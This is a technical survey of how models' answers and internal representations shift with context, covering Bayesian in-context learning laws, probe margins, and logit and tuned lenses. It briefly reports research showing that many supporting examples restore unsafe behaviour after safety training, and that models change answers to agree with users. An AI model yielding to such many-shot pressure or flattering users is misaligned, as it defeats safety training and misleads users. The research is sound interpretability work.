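The formula's four parameters were fitted separately for each persona to 725 values, one for every combination of 25 shot counts and 29 steering strengths. Each value was an average over 100 random contexts. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of r = 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples. It fell to 0.87 for traits that the models already showed readily, such as an interest in science. In a task without personas, the examples rotated the labels "positive",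 "neutral" and "negative" on sentences about finance. The model needed many more shots to learn the new meanings, but the formula's predictions still reached r = 0.96.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers held out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and never held out shot counts, so most predictions filled a gap between curves already used in the fit. Also, when much of the data lies near 0 or 1, a formula that gets both plateaus right will have a high correlation even if it misplaces the climb between them by several shots. The linear effect of steering also holds only over a limited range. With very strong steering, the probability of the persona's answer went to 0.5, even after many examples.

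### Where the answer flips

A sterner test is the crossover point N*, the number of shots at which the log-odds reach zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

provided that a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the target is already ahead with no examples. Predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

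In the worked example, b = −6, γ = 1, α = ½ and there is no steering, so N* = 6² = 36. This is the row of the earlier table where the two answers tie. Only b changes in the next table.

| Prior log-odds (b) | Probability of target at 0 shots | Crossover point (N*) | Probability of target at 36 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0180 | 16 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 25 | 0.73 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 36 | 0.50 |
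| −7 | 0.0009 | 49 | 0.27 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 64 | 0.12 |

With no examples, all five models would almost never give the target answer, yet the last takes four times as many shots to flip as the first. The discount causes much of this spread. Without it (α = 0), each unit of b would move the crossover by one shot.

The discount also spreads the rise in probability over more shots. For b = −6, the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 between about 14 and 67 shots, which few people would call sudden. A stronger prior makes the change look more abrupt relative to the number of shots before it. With b = −12, the crossover comes at 144 shots, and the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between 96 and 202 shots, as the context roughly doubles.

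If the formula held exactly, a researcher could forecast the flip very early. The log-odds at 0, 1 and 4 shots are −6, −5 and −4, so the evidence is 1 nat after one shot and 2 nats after four. Evidence that doubles when N quadruples implies an exponent of ½, which gives N* = 36. The researcher could calculate this after only 4 shots, when the target's probability is still 0.018. However, the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the log-odds at 4 shots were −4.2, the same calculation would give N* = 68.

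Subtracting the zero-shot reading separates the effect of the evidence from the prior, which is useful even without a forecast. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this by giving models scientific findings one at a time and measuring how far the log-odds move from each model's first forecast. The model that moved most, Qwen3 without reasoning, also had the worst Brier score, so a model that responds strongly to evidence does not necessarily forecast well.

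### An earlier Bayesian law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of the next example directly. After n examples of a task, it is

p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the right task and ρ₋ that of the alternatives. P₊ is the probability of an example under the right task, P₋ is its probability under the alternatives, and K measures how much the model learns from each example. The formula is a weighted average of P₊ and P₋, in which the log-odds of the weight on P₊ are

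log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn log(P₊/P₋)

This is the undiscounted sum from the start of the derivation, where K sets the speed. The curve levels off at P₊, which can be well below 1.

They first fitted the Bayesian law to small GPT-2-style models that they had trained on artificial text from five random sources, all equally common. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the training data. To test forecasting, they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had an error of 0.049 (as a fraction of the average probability), against 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. However, it only did better when simplified to use fewer parameters. The full version had the largest error, 0.182.

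The Bayesian law's advantage disappeared on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Across tasks that included reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for the logistic curve, which has no Bayesian derivation. Most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

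The fitted parameters are still informative. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In the worked example, safety training that lowers b from −6 to −8 would delay the flip from 36 to 64 shots but not prevent it.

### When the evidence changes direction

All the examples in the persona experiments supported the target persona. In real conversations, later text often contradicts earlier text. Bigelow and colleagues' derivation covers that case, although they didn't test it. With n₊ examples for the target and n₋ against it, the evidence term becomes γ(n₊ − n₋)/N^α, where N is the total number of examples. In the worked example, adding 12 contrary examples to 64 supporting ones would be enough to reverse the answer, regardless of the order of the 76 examples.

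Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied such a reversal in *When Context Sticks*, using small transformers that they trained themselves. Each context began with up to 20 examples of a linear function of two numbers and continued with up to 20 of a quadratic one. The model then predicted the value of the quadratic function at a new point. They scored the prediction by its squared error, which varies continuously, and averaged the score over 1,000 batches for each combination of linear and quadratic example counts.

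With no linear examples and more than two quadratic ones, the error was almost zero. Adding linear examples at the start raised it. Further quadratic examples lowered it again, but each helped less than the one before, and the model needed more of them after a longer run of linear examples. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first. The one exception was that a few linear examples reduced the error when the best-performing model had very few quadratic ones, perhaps by favouring functions with less curvature.

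Training history affected the recovery as much as the context did. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic examples, but did noticeably worse after a switch to linear ones. Models trained on both in random order recovered least. Rød and colleagues suggest that the models trained on one task after the other had partly forgotten the earlier task. One could also describe their uneven recovery as the effect of a Bayesian prior favouring the most recent task.

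This interference is hard to count for or against the theory. No training sequence switched functions midway, and the functions had no noise, so a mixed context has probability zero under both "all linear" and "all quadratic", and Bayes' rule gives no answer. The experiment does show that old examples keep affecting a model's output after new ones contradict them, and that a continuous error measure can track the recovery step by step.

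### What a good fit leaves open

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence that a model infers anything. With two possible answers, the softmax makes each answer's probability a sigmoid of the difference between their logits, whatever produced that difference. Suppose some attention heads copy answers from similar earlier examples, and each copy adds a little to the target answer's logit. The probability would then follow the same curve, even though nothing in the model represented a persona. The additive effect of steering is only slightly stronger evidence, because a small change to the representations of almost any smooth system changes its output roughly linearly.

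Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared the two explanations in a task where a model learns the links of a hidden graph from its context. They fitted the same kind of sigmoid, intervened on the model's representations, and concluded that the model copies and infers structure at the same time. If that is right, γ and α describe the combined effect of both mechanisms.

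Averaging can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to means over 100 contexts, and they report that it fits averages better than raw data. If the target's probability jumped from 0 to 1 at one example in every context, and the square root of the jump point followed a logistic distribution across contexts with mean 6 and scale 1, the average probability at N shots would be exactly σ(√N − 6). This is the worked example's curve, though no context changes gradually.

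The restriction to two hypotheses also matters, because "not a narcissist" covers an ordinary assistant, a psychopath and much else, which predict different examples. A context might first rule out the ordinary assistant and only later separate the narcissist from the psychopath. The log-odds would then rise in stages, which a single power of N can't reproduce.

### Results that would count against it

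Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent examples shouldn't matter, and researchers can check this without fitting a curve. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites earlier work in which order did matter, and other work suggesting that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders. That would explain why averages over random contexts fit so well.

Another consequence is the martingale property. Suppose the target's probability is 0.3 and the model generates the next example itself. That example may raise or lower the probability, but the average over all the examples the model might generate must still be 0.3, because on average a model can't learn anything from its own output. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that a predictor with this property behaves as if it were uncertain about some hidden quantity, even if it wasn't designed with one. *Position*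 (2026), a paper on using Bayesian methods to coordinate AI agents, summarises tests from 2024 in which language models violated both this condition and the one about order.

The form of the evidence shouldn't matter to an ideal observer either. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a one-sentence summary stating how many were heads. They then added 16 new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses the original evidence counted as, which should be 64. The list counted as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151, and the largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when a list and a summary led to the same estimate, the new tosses usually moved it by different amounts. Two contexts with equal log-odds may therefore need different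 amounts of new evidence to flip the answer.

Li and colleagues also qualify the idea that steering changes the prior. When they applied the steering vector at every position, it shifted the log-odds by a constant that new evidence didn't remove, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula implies. When they added it only once, at the end of the old tosses, 16 new tosses largely erased its effect in the two models with 8 billion parameters, while a neutral passage of the same length left it intact. In a newer model with 27 billion parameters, the effect lasted about as well as that of ordinary evidence. Their explanation is that most of these models keep no running tally and re-estimate the answer from the text each time, so an added belief that the text doesn't support doesn't last.

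Written reasoning changes how a model's answers respond to evidence. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. Filbry and colleagues similarly found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly, and that modern reasoning models could compute exact posteriors. As the same context grows, answers may therefore follow different curves depending on whether the model is forced to answer immediately or reasons first.

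The most direct evidence against steady accumulation would be a single context in which the log-odds stay flat and then jump by several nats at one example. Bayes' rule allows such a jump if the example is far more probable under one hypothesis than the other, so a researcher would need to move the example earlier or replace it with an ordinary one. If the jump still happens at the same context length, the example's content did not cause it, and the discounted sum can't account for it.

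## What does a probe's raw score show that its accuracy hides?

Output log-odds track only the answers that a researcher has listed. A conversation might change how a model represents a topic before it changes those odds, and researchers train probes on the representations to check for this. They often report a probe's accuracy, which is as coarse as the greedy answer because it depends only on which side of a boundary each score falls on.

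### From a representation to a score

A linear probe has one weight for each number in a representation. To train one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, runs them through the language model, and saves the representation h of each text at a fixed layer and token position. Training finds a weight vector w and a constant b. The probe's score for any representation is then

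z = w·h + b

where w·h is the dot product. This score is the probe logit. The sigmoid function converts it into a probability that the statement is true, and the probe assigns the label "true" when z is above zero, where that probability passes one half.

Most researchers choose w and b by logistic regression, which minimises the average negative log-probability of the right labels. Because representations have thousands of dimensions, some w will almost always separate a few hundred examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on examples left out of training. The penalty affects the size of the scores, so a logit of 4 from one probe may mean no more than a logit of 2 from another.

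Probe logits are easy to confuse with the model's own logits, which come from its output layer. The researcher computes the probe logit z outside the model, and the model may not use the direction w.

Suppose a researcher has a probe that separates factual from non-factual answers, and applies it to both possible answers to each of 50 questions as a conversation gets longer. Suppose also that the scores are the same for all 50 questions.

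| Turns so far | Score of factual answer | Score of non-factual answer | Probability that the factual answer is factual | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | 0.98 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.77 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 8 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0% |

The score falls from 4 to 0.5 while accuracy stays at 100%. A further fall of 0.8 takes accuracy to 0%. Real questions would cross zero at different turns, so accuracy would fall less abruptly, but it still wouldn't reflect any change in a question's score before that score crossed zero. The probability also changes little at first, falling by only 0.06 as the score, which is a logit, falls by its first 1.5.

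### The margin between two answers

Accuracy can also exaggerate a change. If a conversation lowered every score in the first row by 5, the factual answers would score −1 and the non-factual ones −9. The probe would classify every answer as non-factual and its accuracy would drop to 50%, even though the scores of the two kinds of answer would be as far apart as before.

Subtracting one score from the other avoids this problem. Lampinen and colleagues define the margin of a set of questions as

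margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ(q, a) is the probe logit for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. A negative margin means that, on balance, the answers have switched sides. The constant b cancels, as does anything that the context adds equally to both answers. If "yes" is the factual answer to exactly half the questions, a drift that raises the score of every "yes" cancels as well.

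Because the margin is a sum, it grows with the number of questions, so comparing two sets requires dividing each margin by the size of its set. A few questions with large changes can also reverse the sign of the total, which makes the questions worth plotting separately.

### How Gemma's margins changed

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, then checked the results by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They appended both "Yes" and "No" to every question and measured at the answer token, so they could score answers that the model would never have chosen. They trained the probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for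 testing. The main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

The first probe, trained only on questions in an empty prompt, failed a test in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after two examples, in one of which the assistant confirmed that the Earth is larger than the sun. A probe for ethical answers behaved the same way. These probes had apparently learned something closer to "the answer expected here", which in an ordinary prompt matches the facts.

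The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by the real facts. A probe can fit both the original and opposite-day questions only if its direction doesn't depend on which answer the prompt calls for. They then replayed two conversations. One was the conversation about consciousness, taken from a published exchange with a chatbot. The other was a script in which the assistant begins by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

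This improved probe produced the reversal already described for the consciousness questions. The chakra questions also reversed, while the margins on generic questions held in both conversations. The original probe gave similar results, so training against one kind of distortion had not protected against another. A reversal would appear whichever answers the researchers labelled as factual, so it matters little here that the correct answers to questions about consciousness are open to dispute.

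The model's own answers changed too. This table gives the share that were factual.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers measured the margins after every turn but reported the accuracies only for whole contexts, so the experiment can't show whether the representations shifted before the answers did.

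An extra turn at the end of the chakras conversation produced a change that accuracy missed. The user told the model it had been undergoing an evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its responses, and the scripted reply criticised the earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions rose much of the way back but stayed below zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, about the same as before.

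Gemma had not written the replayed conversations, so they might have been unrepresentative. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, the margins reversed in much the same way. Stories had much less effect. The margins hardly changed after one about a civilisation inside the sun, written at the user's request, and moved somewhat more after one about a conscious language model that shared the tested model's name.

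The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. This could be due to size itself or because the small model handles long contexts less well. Qwen3 14B showed a reversal on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions factually with an empty prompt, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal on those questions.

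### Role-play or belief?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to the role the text gives the model. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The weak effect of stories and the quick partial recovery after the self-criticism also fit this explanation.

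The rival reading is that a conversation changes what the model believes. In Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian sense of "belief", playing a role is itself the result of a belief about who is speaking, so the two readings agree. They conflict only if "belief" means that the model now treats its own consciousness as a fact about the world. Such a belief should persist when the speaker changes, and the scripted argument suggests that this one doesn't. It should also affect the model's conclusions on related questions, which the experiment did not test.

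Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play had little effect on factual representations. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then applied a truth probe to statements that are false today. The figure would have accepted some of these statements, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, and rejected others. A prompt describing the figure made the model identify as that person in every test, but the probe gave both kinds of statement similar scores.

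The two experiments used different models, probes and topics, any of which could explain the disagreement. Also, in the conversations about consciousness and chakras, the assistant repeatedly made the claims that the questions later covered. The descriptions of Darwin never mention the aether, and a model might well play Darwin convincingly without changing how it represents the claim about the aether.

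### Did the state change, or the meaning of the direction?

Because the probe's weights stay fixed while the conversation grows, a falling margin has two possible explanations. The model may separate the two answers less clearly than before, or it may separate them just as clearly along a different direction, which the probe measures badly.

Suppose the factual and non-factual answers lie 8 units apart along some direction, and the probe's vector w has length 1 and initially points in that direction. If the conversation turns the separating direction by an angle θ, the probe measures a margin of 8 cos θ. At 60° the margin is 4, at 90° it is zero, and at 120° it is −4. The answers are still 8 units apart in every case, and a new probe would separate them perfectly.

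In the Gemma experiment, the margins on generic questions stayed stable, which is evidence against a rotation that affected all facts alike, but not against one confined to the conversation's topic. They were stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where the probe did best on generic questions, including within the conversations. However, the reversal persisted through the later layers, so it probably didn't depend on this choice.

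A probe can also begin to track a different property. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it unchanged to the next turn. When the user simply asked again, the probe's estimated probability of correctness rose by 0.32 on average for answers that were wrong both times. It fell when a user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. Tran concludes that, after the first turn, the probe tracked the answer the model kept rather than the truth. The effect persisted on unseen questions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not in four other models, so researchers can't assume it will appear or correct for it by a standard amount.

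Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that sparse autoencoders wrongly assume stable features. These interpretability tools are networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features, summed over tokens. In Bayesian terms, summing the penalty this way amounts to a prior belief that the features at each position are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under this prior, a representation should need about as many features at token 1,000 as at token 10.

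Their measurements on two language models contradict this assumption. Representations at later positions in the text took steadily more dimensions to describe, and the previous 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variance in a token's representation. They propose splitting each representation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. On short stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while standard sparse autoencoders mostly grouped them by word.

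Researchers who use a fixed probe make a comparable assumption, that one boundary is right at every context length. But a feature's statistics can change while its meaning stays the same, as they would if a feature for French text became more common through a document. The reversals in Gemma are more direct evidence of unstable meaning, though they come from only a few conversations.

Some fixed probes still work when the context changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) used one to detect errors in matching entities to facts given in the context. The probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material changed, and in five when two of these changed together.

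### Control questions and neutral contexts

Raw scores need a comparison because almost any context moves them. In another version of their experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model 32 questions and answers about a figure's life without naming the person. At one layer, the average score fell by 0.50 for falsehoods the figure would have accepted, by 1.38 for falsehoods the figure would have rejected, and by 3.26 for plain truths unconnected with the period. The accepted falsehoods therefore rose by 0.88 relative to the rejected ones, although the drop in their raw score alone would suggest that the context made them count as less true.

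Neutral contexts of the same length show how much of such a difference comes from the content. Encyclopaedia-style facts produced a gap of 0.33 to 0.36, and facts about the wrong historical figures produced one of 0.67. So about three quarters of the original gap had little to do with which person the context described.

Even these comparisons depend on the probe working in the format where the researcher applies it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain sentences. At the layer that gave these figures, it ranked true sentences above false ones no better than chance when they were in chat format. At a deeper layer, where the probe worked in chats, the gap was 0.46.

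Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied the same weakness at the scale of single sentences by measuring how far a premise placed before a hypothesis moved a truth probe's output. In Llama 2 7B, an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, often moved the output of probes trained without premises about as far as a relevant premise did. When a logistic-regression probe was trained with premises, irrelevant premises moved its output on science questions a little over half as far as relevant ones, down from roughly as far.

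### Refitting at several context lengths

A researcher can test whether information has moved or disappeared by training a new probe at each context length and comparing it with the original. If the original probe's margin shrinks but the new probe separates unseen questions well, the information has moved to another direction. If both probes do worse, the distinction has weakened, or has at least become harder for a linear probe to detect.

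*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models deciding whether to join a group conversation. A probe trained on three-line summaries performed near chance on full conversations, yet training probes on the full conversations revealed much the same overall pattern. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, also reports that probes struggle with long contexts and conversations of several turns.

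In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary facts, logic or fiction were close to chance at detecting when Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all these kinds of falsehood together detected each of them well. A probe's failure in a new setting is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

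Their work also offers a better way to compare an old probe with a new one. The ordinary cosine of the angle between two weight vectors counts all dimensions equally, although representations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues instead use

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations in the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

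Refitting the probe can hide a reversal. A new probe is trained on the real facts, so if the answers have switched sides, its direction will flip to match and its margin will still be positive. Only the original probe can show the switch. Each refit also needs enough questions for separate training and testing. Tran's probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones in every pair from its training questions, but in only 85% of pairs from new questions.

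### Calibration at each context length

A rough way to correct for shifting scores is to measure every score against control statements in the same context:

calibrated score = (z − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

where m₀ is the average score of false controls and m₁ that of true ones. Suppose that in an empty prompt the controls average −4 and 4, and a disputed claim scores −2. After ten turns the controls average −7 and −1, and the claim scores −4. Its raw score has fallen by 2, but its calibrated score has risen from 0.25 to 0.5.

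This correction removes any change that also affects the controls, even a real one. After Gemma's self-criticism, for example, it would have hidden the shrinking margin on generic questions. The result is also noisy when the gap between the controls is small. Plotting the controls' raw scores next to the calibrated curve is safer than plotting the curve alone.

If the researcher wants to read the probe's output as a probability, it should also match how often the answers are correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting answers into bins according to their predicted probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, calculate it separately for each turn T:

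ECE@T = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |share correct in bin k − average predicted probability in bin k|

where n is the number of answers at that turn and nₖ the number in bin k.

In one study, researchers trained small neural probes to predict whether a model's answers to questions were correct while a user tried to change its mind. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, a probe calibrated on all turns together had an error of 8.4% over the whole dataset, but 6.6% at the first turn and 21.3% at the second. Calibrating each turn separately reduced the errors at those two turns to 5.0% and 2.3%. Calibration also varies with subject matter. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probes were noticeably worse calibrated on mental-health conversations than on some other datasets.

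Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the score still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If 60% of answers are correct, a probe that gives every answer a 0.6 probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

### Causal tests

None of these checks shows that the model uses the direction a probe has found. Researchers test this by steering the model along the direction and seeing whether later computations change as expected. When Schouten and colleagues moved premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the probe's probability for hypotheses that followed from them fell by up to about ten percentage points.

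Repeating an intervention after different amounts of context tests whether a probe's direction still affects answers in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues trained probes on the token just before the answer to predict whether the factual answer was "yes". In an empty prompt, pushing the representation along the probe's direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". The effect on consciousness questions did not reverse after the consciousness conversation. This experiment used a different token position from the margin measurements, so it can't show what caused the margins to reverse.

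A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction separated true from false statements in every domain, but pushing along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along domain-specific directions improved them. A probe can therefore read a property accurately from a direction that has little effect on the model's answer.

### Changes within a turn

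Lampinen and colleagues count a user's message and the model's reply as one turn. If the margin is positive after turn 3 and negative after turn 4, the change could have come from the user's message, come from one sentence of the reply, or built up gradually over both. The first opposite-day measurement comes after both the user's instruction and the assistant's acceptance, so it can't separate their effects.

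Sparse measurement can hide a change completely. In the scripted argument, the scores depended on which copy was speaking. A researcher who measured only after every second message would have seen scores for only one copy, and might have concluded that the representations were stable.

Asking the questions after every message would separate the effect of the user's message from the effect of the assistant's reply. The researcher can locate a change more precisely by cutting the conversation after each sentence and asking the same questions there. But an assistant's reply that stops halfway is an unusual context, so the cut versions need their own controls, such as a neutral reply cut at the same length.

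## Can intermediate layers reveal an answer before the model gives it?

A probe needs labelled examples, and the model might not use the direction the probe finds when producing its answer. The logit lens requires no labels or training. It applies the model's output layer to the intermediate representation at each layer, which gives a provisional prediction in the same units as the final one.

### The logit lens

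The update that each layer adds to its vector can be written as

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the representation at layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is the next update. The final vector is therefore hₗ plus all the updates that follow, and the logit lens leaves those out. The researcher takes hₗ at the last token position and applies the model's usual last steps to it, which are the final normalisation, the output matrix W and the softmax:

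pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

At the last layer, no updates are missing, so the lens gives the model's actual output. Only one direction affects the log-odds between two single-token answers, as at the output, so the lens resembles a linear probe whose direction comes from the output matrix.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's provisional predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. The method worked much worse on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the method's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

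The lens assumes that an intermediate layer already stores an answer along the direction the output layer will read, but models don't have to work that way. Skipping the later layers' updates also causes errors. If those layers add 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every prompt, the lens's log-odds will always be 3 too low. Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the averages of the final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes.

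The lens can fail even when the answers are single letters. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), models chose between A and B, but the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word. A researcher can still calculate the log-odds of A against B in those layers, but this compares two tokens to which the lens assigns low probability. Their combined probability is therefore also worth recording at every layer.

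### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct these errors. It adds a trained matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ for each layer:

qₗ = softmax(W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It starts with Aₗ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution qₗ:

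KL(p ‖ qₗ) = Σᵥ p(v) log[p(v) / qₗ(v)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training fits the lens to the model's prediction without using the right answer, so it does little to teach the lens facts that the model lacks.

In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) and much lower bias than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens's predictions, erased each one from the model's representations, and measured how much the model's final output changed. The rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89.

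A lens trained to match a model's final output can report an answer before the model has worked it out. For example, when a question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, the lens can report "Madrid" at a layer that has only identified "Spain", because "Spain" predicts "Madrid" very well. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this tendency, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it is stronger in the tuned lens than in the logit lens.

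*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer method that replaces the trained correction with a measured one. It computes softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)), where the matrix Jₗ records how much a small change in each number of hₗ changes the final vectors, averaged over 1,000 prompts. That average includes later token positions, so the lens ranks words the model is disposed to produce now or later, and its scores are not directly comparable with the log-odds of the next token. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

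### A table of layers and context lengths

A researcher can apply a lens as the context grows and record the target's log-odds in a table with a row for each layer and a column for each context length. The numbers below are invented for a 32-layer model. The last row repeats the earlier worked example, in which the output's log-odds after N shots are −6 + √N.

| Layer | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | 36 shots | 64 shots |
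|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 28 | −3.6 | −2.8 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 32 (output) | −5.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Each column follows one computation through the layers, and each row shows the effect of adding context at a fixed layer. At 16 shots, the target has a probability of 0.62 at layer 20 but 0.12 at the output. The output probability reaches 0.5 only at 36 shots.

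Layer 20 could give 20 shots of warning before the output changes, if it already represents the rule and later layers use it only when the evidence is stronger. But the later layers could instead be suppressing the target, in which case the output might never change, however long the context gets. The lens could also be wrong by a fixed amount at layer 20.

An earlier crossing is weak evidence by itself. Each number in layer 20's row is half the output's log-odds plus 1.5, so anyone with the outputs could calculate the row without looking inside the model. The layer would add information only if its curve had a different shape. If its values were −1.0, 1.5, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5, it would have completed 71% of its rise by 4 shots, when the output had completed 14%.

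A researcher can detect a fixed lens error fairly easily by swapping the words that stand for the two answers and repeating the sweep, because an error attached to a word will then favour the other answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used a different correction for tasks with two labels. They counted the right label as chosen if its probability exceeded its median over the dataset. Applying this correction at each context length would also remove any real shift that affected every question.

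### Misleading examples

To study what happens inside a model when its examples are wrong, Halawi and colleagues gave eleven models text-classification examples with systematically swapped labels. A prompt might, for instance, label every positive review as negative and every negative one as positive. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, followed the false labels more closely as the number of examples grew. After 40 examples, its accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct labels.

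Through about the first 13 layers, however, the logit lens gave similar accuracy for both kinds of prompt. The accuracies then diverged, as later layers made the answers to misleading prompts worse. Averaged over 14 datasets, removing every layer after the 16th raised accuracy on misleading prompts from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy on prompts with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Much of the effect came from a few late attention heads that copied labels from similar examples. Disabling five of them closed 39% of the accuracy gap on average. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, gained only 0.9 points from losing its late layers, less than the standard error.

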